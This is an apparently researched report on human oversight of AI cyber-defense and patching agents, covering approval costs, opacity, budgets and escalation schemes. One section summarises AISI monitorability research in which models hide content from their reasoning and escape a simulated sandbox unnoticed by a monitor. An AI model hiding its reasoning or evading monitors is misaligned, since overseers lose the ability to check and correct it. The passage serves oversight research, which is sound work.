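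Requiring human approval can leave people with a lot of work. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla's April 2026 release of Firefox included 271 fixes for flaws found with one of Anthropic's models, more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average. People at Mozilla decided what to patch. Anthropic acknowledges that findings now arrive faster than teams can fix them.

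CodeMender does more to test its own work. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the agent changing a function, using a language model to check that the function still behaves as before, and correcting the change when this check fails. As of October 2025, human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to an open-source project, whose maintainers then decided whether to accept it. Google DeepMind called this a cautious approach for an early stage, so the policy may have changed.

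OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) presents the initiative as a way to help maintainers without overwhelming them with reports. A human security engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI has good reason to filter the reports, because many projects rely on a few developers. The same article cites research that found that fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied.

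OpenAI reports that in this work, across 41 projects, it and its partners had identified 858 issues and produced 263 patches. Maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches (54%), but that rate could change because the other 120 may be awaiting review. The experts as well as the models contributed to these results, so the rate does not show how often maintainers would accept patches that no person had filtered.

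No clear public evidence shows that any of these three products learned to patch through reinforcement learning on security tasks. Anthropic's two pages do not mention reinforcement learning. On the first, Anthropic credits Claude Security's abilities to applied research that included hacking competitions and searches for flaws in production code, but does not explain how that research affected training. OpenAI calls GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for authorized security work, its strongest yet for finding and helping to patch vulnerabilities. It says the model can develop and test patches and prepare evidence for human review, but this description does not explain how the model acquired those abilities. These models may well have been trained with reinforcement learning on general programming, which could also improve their patches.

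### Automated responses now in production

In intrusion response, by contrast, playbooks already isolate machines on live networks without approval, but they follow rules that people wrote. Even when a detector trained by machine learning raises the alert, a fixed rule selects the response. Rice and colleagues knew of no learned response policy in production, and in the Swedish cyber-range evaluation, learned agents interrupted only simulated employees.

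Language models mostly help with the steps that come before choosing a response. Anthropic, for example, offers tools that give analysts background on raw signs of an attack, such as which group may be behind it, but the analyst still chooses how to respond.

Organizations probably let playbooks isolate a machine without approval because isolation is quick, affects a limited number of people and is usually easy to reverse. Waiting an hour for approval is also riskier when an intruder is already moving through the network. A merged patch changes software for everyone who installs it, and its mistakes may stay hidden for months, so the same company might insist on reading every patch. Isolation can still do harm, especially if the machine runs a payment system or medical equipment.

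People approve a playbook's responses in advance. They decide that a certain alert justifies a certain response, and the software then applies that rule to every match. This works because the rule is short enough to read. Nobody can approve a neural network's future choices in the same way, so replacing a playbook with a learned policy would give the software more discretion, even if the list of possible responses stayed the same.

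### Why attackers' speed makes approval costly

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports Google's finding that attackers have begun to fully automate the exploitation of newly patched flaws. A team that takes two weeks to install a patch is therefore at greater risk than before.

This threat is a stronger argument for installing patches faster than for merging them without review. It begins once a patch is public, after maintainers have finished their review. Skipping the review would make the patch available sooner but would not shorten the time each user takes to install it. Review delays matter more when attackers already know about a flaw that has no patch, because every user stays exposed until the maintainers finish.

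The number of urgent patches is also growing. In October 2026, AI tools helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. In November, the security startup Calif used AI to help find a flaw in Java, and US authorities urged organizations to install Oracle's update. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), said AI's discoveries create "enormous pressure" to patch immediately and often all at once, which strains systems built for a slower pace.

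Operators cannot always install patches faster. Anthropic notes that power grids, water systems and factories often use technology that their operators cannot take offline to patch. For these operators, an agent that wrote a perfect patch in 45 minutes would remove only part of the delay.

Speed is also of little use if the patch is wrong. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). If he is right, attackers have more to gain than defenders from letting AI work unsupervised. An attacker can also try again after failing, while a defender who installs a bad patch may take down a working service.

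### The November 2026 outages

A series of outages that month drew attention to the risks of changing important systems quickly. Former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws fast can cause downtime if people are not careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). But officials tied only one of the main outages to security patching.

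| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause | Specific link to security patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools worldwide | A server upgrade failed because of a defect in an earlier network fix | None stated; Microsoft did not give the fix's purpose |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Departing flights nationwide, for over four hours | A network malfunction, which officials blamed on old technology | None stated |
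| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions | A software bug that affected internal hardware | None stated |
| November 17 | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update | None stated |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified communications | Scheduled routine maintenance | Yes, to the PHP patches |

Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA outage to patching for the PHP flaws. He told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency described the outage as scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with his account.

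Clayton also told interviewers, in general terms, that institutions were patching and upgrading their systems, and that problems like these occur when people take systems down and bring them back up. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that Clayton testified the next day that the rate of patching was increasing and that mixtures of old and new equipment made upgrades difficult. Clayton gave patching as one reason to expect more failures, but in these remarks he did not attribute the Microsoft, aviation, banking or Apple outages to it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the events "completely unrelated" and said each had a different cause.

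Officials said they had no evidence that a cyberattack caused these outages. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had earlier suggested on television that AI might have grounded the flights, but he told Congress something different. Microsoft said AI and agents did not cause its outage. None of them blamed a patch that an AI system wrote or installed.

The NSA outage is a good example of patching causing downtime, but it was not a test of autonomous patching. Nobody has reported whether the agency shortened its usual checks because of the urgency, or whether a longer approval process would have caught the problem. Testing the patch on a copy of the network might have helped more than requiring another approval.

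Review can also miss a defect that takes months to cause a failure. Microsoft began deploying its faulty network fix in the summer, but the defect did not cause the global outage until a server upgrade in November. After a few days of normal operation, a reviewer would have had little sign that anything was wrong.

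## Why autonomy makes human oversight harder

To oversee an agent, a person has to see what it does, understand why, judge whether the action is right, and stop or reverse it in time. Suppose the agent isolates a payment server at three in the morning. The analyst on duty needs to know that the agent took the server offline, which alerts prompted this, whether an intruder or a backup job caused those alerts, and how to reconnect the server before the shops open.

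The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, uses the related term "monitorability". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. People who can monitor a system may still be unable to intervene, as when an analyst watches a defensive agent take down the wrong server but has no command to stop it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, also counts audits before deployment and investigations after an incident as oversight.

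### Speed

An intruder keeps working while an analyst reads the alert. In CAGE 4, an attacker can gain root access seven ticks after picking a target, so a defender that waits ten ticks for approval acts too late to prevent the takeover. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that two defenders from the second CAGE contest generally cleared a compromised machine within one or two steps of the exploit.

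CAGE 2's reward gives a rough idea of how much these defenders would lose by waiting for human approval. The penalty for each additional step with a compromised server is 1 point, the same as for restoring a healthy machine by mistake. Waiting five steps for approval therefore loses as many points as five mistaken restores. But CAGE 2 does not specify how many minutes a step represents, so a company cannot use these penalties to estimate the harm from a five-minute wait.

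The Swedish cyber-range evaluation is better evidence, because people defended real software during attacks that lasted up to two hours. The five participants allowed less damage than the better of the learned agents against the exploring attacker and more against the focused one. Unlike most analysts, they presumably had no other alerts to handle. Still, the results do not suggest that their speed seriously handicapped them in attacks of that length.

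None of these studies required a person to approve a learned defender's responses before they took effect. Approval delays could plausibly cause serious harm during a fast intrusion, but this remains untested for these agents.

### Volume

A patching agent can work on many flaws at once, and somebody still has to check each result. The best figures on this problem come from Anthropic, which has used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for the more serious ones:

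| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities among those checked | 1,587 |
| Still high or critical after the check | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for reports directly. Anthropic attributes part of the drop at the end to many reports being recent and to some projects fixing flaws without announcing it. But it also says the reports added to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

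Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 vulnerabilities disclosed to 680 projects on its disclosure dashboard as of November 2, with 629 known patches, or about 12%. The company calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step" in disclosing more.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, says in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days. At four hours each, 5,087 reports would take about ten working years to assess. Spread evenly over 680 projects, that is about 30 hours per project, which a company's security team could absorb more easily than a volunteer with another job.

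Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty in February 2026 after receiving many reports of invented vulnerabilities, some with fake evidence of crashes. Later reports were much better, but they still arrived in large numbers, and a good report takes longer to assess than an obviously bad one. Once he has confirmed a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick. A patching agent would therefore save curl little time unless it also helped decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context.

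Many other projects face the same pressure. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions affect large projects most, and that maintainers of those projects rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

One response is for the people running the agent to check less of its output. Anthropic reports that while its researchers validated a Firefox flaw and submitted it to Mozilla with a proposed patch, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send all the inputs in bulk without validating each one. That was reasonable because Mozilla has its own security engineers, but it moved the checking to Mozilla rather than reducing it.

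Another response is to filter reports before maintainers see them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Reviewers could also start with the flaws that a model rates as most severe, but the ratings may not help much. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the disclosed flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, which gives reviewers little guidance on where to start. The maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic may have disclosed the worst flaws first, which would explain a high share but not why the maintainers' ratings differed from Claude's.

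Outsiders have also questioned the totals. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while its dashboard showed 421. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained of missing details and thought something was "fishy" about the data. These doubts affect the exact numbers more than the bottleneck, since Garrity and Schneier both point out how few of the flaws had been fixed.

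Most of these figures count reports rather than patches written by agents, so they measure the burden of reviewing patches only indirectly. That burden could be heavy, because a patch can pass its tests without fixing the flaw, so reviewers cannot rely on the tests alone. But volume is less of an obstacle when the code's owner reviews the patches. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers.

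### Opacity in learned defenders

A small policy network produces a probability for each action but no explanation. If it restores a database server, the operator can look up its weights and the alerts it received, but neither gives a reason that a person could check.

Claypoole and colleagues tried to recover some of the missing information for CARDIFF, which won the second CAGE contest, and Mindrake, which came third. They ran each defender for 9,000 episodes. Before each of its actions, they saved the simulator's own record of which machines the attacker controlled and with what rights, so they could compare each machine's condition before and after the action.

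Of the two defenders, Mindrake mostly planted decoys, while about 56% of CARDIFF's actions were Removes. Remove works only when the attacker has ordinary user rights on a machine, and Removes in that situation made up just 0.26% of CARDIFF's actions, so more than 99% of its Removes accomplished nothing. CARDIFF still scored slightly better than Mindrake against both active attackers. CAGE 2 has no penalty for a useless Remove, so nobody could have discovered this habit from the score.

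Decoys were more effective, reducing the attacker's success at gaining privileged access directly through an exploit by up to 94%. Some of this reduction came with an increase in exploits that gave ordinary access, a less serious kind of break-in.

Between 65% and 70% of the defenders' Restore actions targeted machines where the attacker had only user rights. Claypoole and colleagues conclude that Remove would have worked just as well on those machines, without the penalty. But Restore still works if the attacker escalates to root in the same step, and Remove does not. The defenders may have learned to expect that escalation, or they may have overused Restore. The record of their actions fits both explanations, so it doesn't show why they chose Restore.

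The analysis also depended on the simulator's record of the attacker's true position. A company has no such record during an intrusion, so its analysts could not use this method to tell a wasted Remove from a useful one. They could audit the agent by running the same analysis in a simulator before deployment, but the agent might behave differently on the real network. Some simpler policies avoid much of this problem because a person can read them directly. Hammar and Stadler's defender, for example, uses only a few thresholds, although it also has far fewer responses to choose from.

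### Opacity in language models

A patching agent is easier to follow because it writes down its reasoning as it works and produces a code change that a person can read. But the written reasoning is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from pre-release tests of leading language models. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

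凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

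In another test, researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

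AISI did not study defensive agents specifically or test whether a patching agent hides a poor fix, and many of its results come from models instructed to evade a check. The findings still suggest that a reviewer should not treat an agent's written reasoning as a full account of how it arrived at a patch. If the model realized that its guard covered only one route to a flaw, the reasoning might not mention it. The reviewer can still read the patch itself, but has nothing equivalent to read when a neural network chooses to restore a server.

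### Authority

An agent that only recommends responses cannot take a server offline by itself. To contain an intruder without help, it needs permission to isolate machines, and its errors can then cause outages. AISI notes that, in general, the potential harm from a mistake grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. Narrower permissions limit the damage but also the protection, because an agent that may not act on the payment server cannot contain an intruder there.

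The cyber-range evaluation provides the clearest evidence of this. With simulated employees present, the better-performing learned agent's own responses caused about 72% of its penalty against the focused attacker and 65% against the exploring one. Giving an agent authority to act can also reduce what people see. In the same evaluation, an early blocking command cut machines off from the monitoring system.

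A patching agent allowed to merge its own patches could spread a mistake to everyone who installs the new version. This risk is mostly inferred from the harm that human changes have caused, such as the network fix behind Microsoft's November outage. There is no publicly known case of a learned defender or a self-merging patching agent causing an outage on a production system, but such systems have rarely been in a position to cause one.

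### An experiment in supervision

Rice and colleagues built their audit tools to measure what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender. So far they have used a scripted rule in place of a person. The rule receives an exact list of the CAGE 4 machines the attacker controls. It instructs the agent guarding a compromised machine to restore it, then gives that agent no further instructions for at least 32 steps. The researchers tested the rule with KEEP and H-MARL Expert over 100 episodes of 500 steps, against the standard attacker and the harsher one from their audit.

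The first results were misleading because CybORG silently discards any command that reaches a busy agent, and its log shows the agent as asleep. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both check whether an agent is free before choosing an action, but the supervisor's commands bypassed that check. The supervisor then waited 32 steps as if its command had worked, and the team lost a point for a Restore that never happened.

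Rice and colleagues therefore compared having the supervisor send each command immediately with consulting it only when an agent was free. Against the harsher attacker, only 60.5% of the immediate commands took effect on KEEP and 35.8% on H-MARL Expert, whose agents were busy more often. With the second method, about 99% took effect on both.

The table shows how much the supervisor changed each defender's average score. Positive numbers are improvements.

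| Attacker | Defender | Score without supervisor | Change, immediate commands | Change, commands held until free | Gain from holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | KEEP | −187 | −12.8 | +12.5 | 25.3 |
| Standard | H-MARL Expert | −136 | −24.3 | +3.3 | 27.6 |
| Harsher | KEEP | −1,116 | +452.3 | +624.9 | 172.7 |
| Harsher | H-MARL Expert | −843 | +98.5 | +414.8 | 316.3 |

Against the standard attacker, supervision seemed to make both defenders worse when the commands went out immediately. Holding the commands removed the harm, but the remaining benefit was small, and for H-MARL Expert it was indistinguishable from zero. Much of the gain from holding came from fewer Restore penalties, which account for 11.9 of the 25.3 points for KEEP and 20.6 of the 27.6 for H-MARL Expert. Against the harsher attacker, fewer penalties account for only 11.8 points for KEEP and 20.9 for H-MARL Expert,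 so most of the gain came from other sources, including the end of the supervisor's pointless 32-step waits.

After this correction, three conclusions that Rice and colleagues had drawn in the first month of the study became weaker or no longer held. One was that H-MARL Expert is harder to direct than KEEP. With immediate commands, the supervisor recovered 14.0% of the extra loss that the harsher attacker caused H-MARL Expert, compared with 48.7% for KEEP. With held commands, the shares were 58.7% and 67.3%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

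In tests of a second rule, which did not interfere when KEEP was already cleaning a compromised machine, frequent commands beat spread-out ones by 162.9 points per episode when the supervisor waited for agents to be free. Each executed command was worth about the same either way. Another conclusion, that a supervisor should spread its commands out, came from comparing up to 77 commands sent as fast as possible with commands sent at gaps of 32 steps. The spread-out commands appeared to be worth 2.6 times as much each, but only 14.6 of the 77 rapid commands had taken effect.

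In the last case, a hand-written defender that planted decoys did 243.6 points worse under supervision than a version without them, which made decoys look harmful. Planting decoys kept the defender's agents busy, so the simulator discarded more of the supervisor's commands and many of the defender's own. When commands were held instead of discarded, the gap fell to 40.7 points.

Rice and colleagues also tested a version in which the supervisor could decide while an agent was busy, and the simulator held its first command until the agent was free. Against the harsher attacker, compared with deciding when the agent was free, this made no detectable difference to KEEP and lowered H-MARL Expert's score by about 30 points. A short delay therefore did little harm in this simulator, but it lasted only as long as the agent's current action, and the supervisor still had perfect information when it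 decided.

A human supervisor would have to work from noisy alerts, so one who issued the same kind of commands would probably add less than this rule did. Using responses other than Restore might let a supervisor add more. Unconfirmed commands are also a problem outside CAGE 4. In the Swedish cyber range, anyone who relied on the agent's faulty records would have thought a machine was contained while the attacker was still using it.

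### The case for acting without approval

Requiring approval can do more harm than it prevents. An intruder on a web server may reach the customer database before an analyst has opened the alert, while isolating a machine by mistake may only keep a few people from working for an hour, until someone reconnects it. The analyst can also be wrong, and two of the people in the cyber-range evaluation did worse than no response at all. Organizations already accept this kind of automation in playbooks that isolate machines without approval.

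A hypothetical example shows when an agent might do better to act without waiting for human approval. Suppose approval takes 20 minutes, an intruder does $100 of harm per minute, and immediate isolation would prevent all of it. A mistaken isolation costs $500 before someone reverses it. If the reviewer would catch every mistake, isolating immediately is cheaper on average when the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 20%. If the reviewer would catch only half the mistakes, the threshold falls to 11%, because waiting prevents fewer of them. If a mistake instead costs $100,000 and can't be undone, the thresholds rise to 98% and 96%, so waiting for even the less reliable reviewer is better unless an intrusion is almost certain.

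The argument for autonomy is fairly strong when responses are reversible. In the cyber-range evaluation, the agent trained with noise did better than the fixed rule, which worked much like a crude playbook, so an organization that already let such a rule act alone would have done better to replace it with the agent. A carefully written playbook that reacts only to selected alerts would be harder to beat, but the evaluation did not test one.

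A response that is easy to reverse once can become a burden when an agent repeats it all day. In the cyber range, the better agent responded to many false alarms, which helped make it worse than no response against the focused attacker. Each mistake was reversible, but someone would have had to notice and reverse it. When an agent acts before getting approval, the analyst's work shifts from approving responses to finding and undoing the wrong ones, which takes just as much attention if there are many.

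Whether a response is reversible also depends on the machine. An office laptop is easy to reconnect after being isolated, but isolating medical equipment during a procedure may cause harm that reconnecting it cannot repair. Restoring a machine from a clean image can destroy recent work and evidence of how the intruder got in, so it counts as irreversible unless someone has saved a copy first.

The argument is weaker for patches. Maintainers can withdraw a bad patch from their own code, but they cannot remove it from the machines of everyone who installed it. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, and they may still be able to exploit it if the patch is incomplete. Skipping the review saves relatively little time. Serious flaws in Anthropic's program took two weeks to patch on average, so even a full day spent reading the patch would be a small part of the total.

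Unsupervised patching makes more sense when a company runs the software itself and can return to the previous version within minutes. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company might reasonably risk trying a patch on its own servers before anyone has read it. The same patch in a public software library would reach people who had no part in that decision and might not know how to undo the change.

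## Methods for limiting and supervising the agents

Researchers have tried several arrangements between requiring human approval for every response and letting the agent act with full autonomy. Operators can change an agent's priorities while it runs, cap how often it takes disruptive actions, or have it refer uncertain decisions to a human. Patches also have older safeguards from ordinary software maintenance.

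### Changing priorities without retraining

A defender's priorities come from its reward, and changing them usually means training it again. In October 2026, researchers at the software company Kitware described a way around this in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. At every step, their program mixes the trained policy with a second policy that reflects the operators' current priority:

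$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{align}}$ is the second policy, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the second policy's influence. Suppose the trained policy would restore the login server with probability 0.2 and the second policy with probability 0.8. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the mixed policy restores it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

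The second policy needs no training. The Kitware team chose three goals: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) and availability (keeping services running). They linked each goal to some or all of the login, database and website servers, which their version of the CAGE 2 reward leaves out. A formula scores every action by how much it protects those servers, and the second policy favors high-scoring actions.

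An operator chooses the goal and the value of $\alpha$ and can change both during an incident, but does not approve individual actions. The method also does not forbid any actions. If the trained policy gives an unwanted action a 20% chance and the second policy gives it zero, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 still leaves a 10% chance of that action at every step.

In the adaptive version, a simple rule sets $\alpha$ to 1 while the defender can see that an attacker has affected a priority server, and to 0 otherwise. The defender therefore reacts one step late.

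The team tested the method on simulated networks of 16 to 61 hosts, with five trained agents for each size. They compared it with reward shaping, which adds a bonus during training for actions that serve the goal. The table shows results for the availability goal, which covers all three kinds of server, against an attacker that wanders the network looking for those servers. The harm score measures damage to the servers, so lower is better. Rewards closer to 0 are better, but they are comparable only within a row because episodes are longer on larger networks.

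| Hosts | Monitoring only: reward | Original policy: reward | Original policy: harm | Adaptive mixing: reward | Adaptive mixing: harm | Reward shaping: reward | Reward shaping: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3,199 | −588 | 0.61 | −1,842 | 0.08 | −1,146 | 0.01 |
| 31 | −5,483 | −1,054 | 0.60 | −5,353 | 0.08 | −2,513 | 0.02 |
| 46 | −8,343 | −2,102 | 0.59 | −11,206 | 0.08 | −2,974 | 0.48 |
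| 61 | −9,248 | −2,358 | 0.61 | −17,074 | 0.08 | −2,938 | 0.61 |

Adaptive mixing protected the priority servers equally well at every network size, but the rest of the network fared worse as the number of hosts grew. With 61 hosts, adaptive mixing lost seven times as many points as the original policy and nearly twice as many as a defender that only monitored. The losses were smaller when the goal was confidentiality, which involves fewer servers. With that goal and 61 hosts, adaptive mixing scored −4,332 on average and roughly halved the harm, to 0.32.

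Reward shaping was clearly better on the two smaller networks but failed to protect availability on the largest one. The paper suggests that as the network grows, the bonus becomes too rare or diluted for an agent to learn from. It concludes that reward shaping fails at scale, but this is less clear for confidentiality. On 61 hosts, agents trained with the largest bonus still reduced harm to 0.35, almost as much as adaptive mixing did, and earned a slightly better reward.

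The paper's conclusion relies heavily on another measure, the share of steps in which the agent takes an action that serves the goal. The same agents scored only 0.06 on it for confidentiality. But the way the measure is defined favors mixing policies. The original policy scores 0 and the second scores 1, so an equal mix scores about 0.5 on a network of any size. An agent that prevented damage with a few well-timed actions would score badly.

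When the attacker ignored the priority servers, adaptive mixing performed almost as well as the original policy. On 16 hosts with the confidentiality goal, it averaged −731, compared with −729 for the original policy and −804 for a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5. The method therefore seems best suited to occasional threats against a few important machines. On a real network, though, false alarms could switch it on.

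### Operational budgets

Mixing policies changes which actions an agent prefers, but an organization may also want to limit how many disruptive actions it takes in total. In June 2026, Silva proposed three budgets for the team of five defenders in CAGE 4. In each 500-step episode, the team may use:

- 50 Restores
- 10 Restores ordered when the defender sees no alert
- 20 commands that block or reopen traffic between zones

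A person sets the limits in advance and does not approve each action. Silva chose these numerical limits to test the method and recommends that organizations set their own, based on their service agreements, firewall change rules and number of analysts.

The budgets enter training as prices. Besides estimating whether an action earned more reward than expected, the program estimates whether it used more of each budget than expected. It combines the two and updates each price after a batch of episodes:

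$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}^{\,\text{reward}}_t - \sum_k \lambda_k \hat{A}^{\,k}_t, \qquad \lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + 0.01\,(\bar{c}_k - B_k)\right)$$

Each budget $k$ has a limit $B_k$ and a penalty $\lambda_k$ per unit of use, and $\bar{c}_k$ is the team's average use per episode. Penalties start at zero. With a limit of 50 Restores and a step size of 0.01, if the team averages 350 Restores per episode in the first batch, the penalty per Restore rises by 0.01 × (350 − 50) = 3. An action with a reward advantage of +2 that used one more Restore than expected then has a total advantage of 2 − 3 = −1, so training makes it less likely.

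Once the team has used up a budget, the program also blocks further actions that would draw on it until the episode ends.

Silva compared two agents trained with budgets. C-MAPPO-GAT has the penalties and the hard stop. ACD³-GAT adds several features, including extra weight on the worst episodes and a program that screens each action for its likely effect on the network.

| Defender | Average Restores per episode | Episodes over the Restore limit | Average score |
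|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
| MAPPO-GAT, trained on reward alone | 355.4 | 100% | −3,979 |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |
| ACD³-GAT | 48.2 | 13.8% | −8,144 |

The simpler agent exceeded the limit in only 2 of 600 episodes and stayed within it in every test on unfamiliar network layouts. ACD³-GAT exceeded the limit more often despite the hard stop. The five defenders can order Restores in the same step, which may explain how a team with one Restore left could exceed the limit.

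However, both agents defended the network worse than doing nothing, which also stays within every budget. Silva argues that the lower score has to be accepted because nobody could deploy an agent that breaks its limits, but an organization would have no reason to deploy these agents either.

The poor scores may be due more to the training than to the budget itself. C-MAPPO-GAT used less than a third of its Restores, so it can rarely have reached that limit. The penalty for a Restore can rise by 3 after one bad batch but fall by at most 0.5 per batch, so an early increase may have discouraged useful Restores long afterward. Training was also short, at 100,000 steps (200 episodes), while Dudman and Bull's CAGE 4 agents needed about 300,000 steps or more. H-MARL Expert scored far better with roughly 37 Restores per episode, which suggests that good defense is possible with fewer than 50.

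Silva also tried using a separate model to estimate whether an action is likely to take the team over a budget within the next 100 steps. The program replaces actions that look too risky. In 100 test episodes with ACD³-GAT, this reduced the share of episodes over the Restore limit to 5.0%, but the average score was −7,331, still worse than no response. The team also averaged 105 traffic commands, against a limit of 20, and exceeded that limit in 31% of episodes. Staying within one budget therefore does not mean that the team stays within the others, and for the main comparison Silva gives violation rates only for Restores.

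A hard stop can take effect at a bad moment. If false alarms use up the Restores in the morning, the agent cannot restore a database server in the afternoon. Silva recommends passing the decision to a person when a budget runs out or the agent is unsure, but did not test this with people. In a 30-episode check of the AskHuman feature, the agent's fallback was to do nothing. The feature was also supposed to activate when the agent's confidence fell below a threshold, but this was set to zero, so low confidence could never trigger it.

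### Asking a person when the agent is unsure

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives more detail on when an agent should ask for help. Its system, C-MADF, introduced in April, uses two learned policies. One is rewarded mainly for stopping threats, while the other is rewarded for opposing disruptive responses that lack evidence. Both must follow a map of permitted investigation steps, so neither can go from the first alert to containment without collecting evidence.

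At each step, the system calculates an explainability-transparency score (ETS) between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ETS} = w_1\,\text{Clarity} + w_2\,\text{Completeness} + w_3\,\text{Confidence}$$

Clarity is higher when a few pieces of evidence account for the recommendation and small changes in the data would not change it. Completeness depends partly on how many similar situations the system's training included. Confidence is higher when the preferred action is rated well above the alternatives and the two policies agree. The weights add up to 1.

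The system acts alone when the score is high, collects more evidence when it is middling, and refers the decision to a person when it is low. It also refers the decision to a person when the two policies strongly disagree, whatever the score. The disagreement check is important because a weighted average can hide one low value. With equal weights, a clarity of 0.9, a completeness of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.3 give a score of 0.7, so if the threshold were 0.65, the system could act alone despite its low confidence.

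Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of labeled traffic recorded in a laboratory with internet-connected devices. It detected 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detection systems. Without the cautious policy, the false alarm rate was 21.2%, so including that policy seems useful. But the task was only to label each case as an attack or harmless, and recorded traffic doesn't change when a defender isolates a machine, so the test provides little evidence about containing a live intruder.

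The paper also proves that this kind of filter cannot increase the number of disruptive responses to false alarms, because the filter only holds responses back. It can also hold back correct responses, and the proof does not cover the harm from those delays.

No experiment showed that a higher score improves human decisions. Scores were higher when the evidence was strong and the two policies agreed, but this is partly because agreement is used to calculate the score. The researchers leave the effects on analysts' decision times, overrides and mental load to future work. A useful test would give analysts the same incidents with and without the score, including some where the score is high and the recommendation is wrong.

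The paper does not report how many decisions went to a person, so the analysts' workload is unknown. At a false alarm rate of 1.8%, a company with 10,000 harmless events a day would have 180 false alarms, some of which might need a person's decision. To prevent overload, the researchers suggest grouping related cases and capping the number each analyst receives in a given period, with less risky cases held for a later batch. However, any real intrusion among those cases would continue in the meantime.

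### Reviewing, staging and withdrawing patches

An intrusion-response agent may act hundreds of times a day, while a patch is a single change that can stay in a program for years. Developers can therefore put most of the safeguards for patching agents around the patch itself, and the main options catch different mistakes.

| Safeguard | What it can do | What it can miss | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
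| Independent tests | Find attacks that still work and features that the patch broke | Cases that nobody thought to test | When choosing the tests and judging unclear results |
| Human review | Find patches that hide a symptom or change what the program should do | Defects that show up only in use | Before merging |
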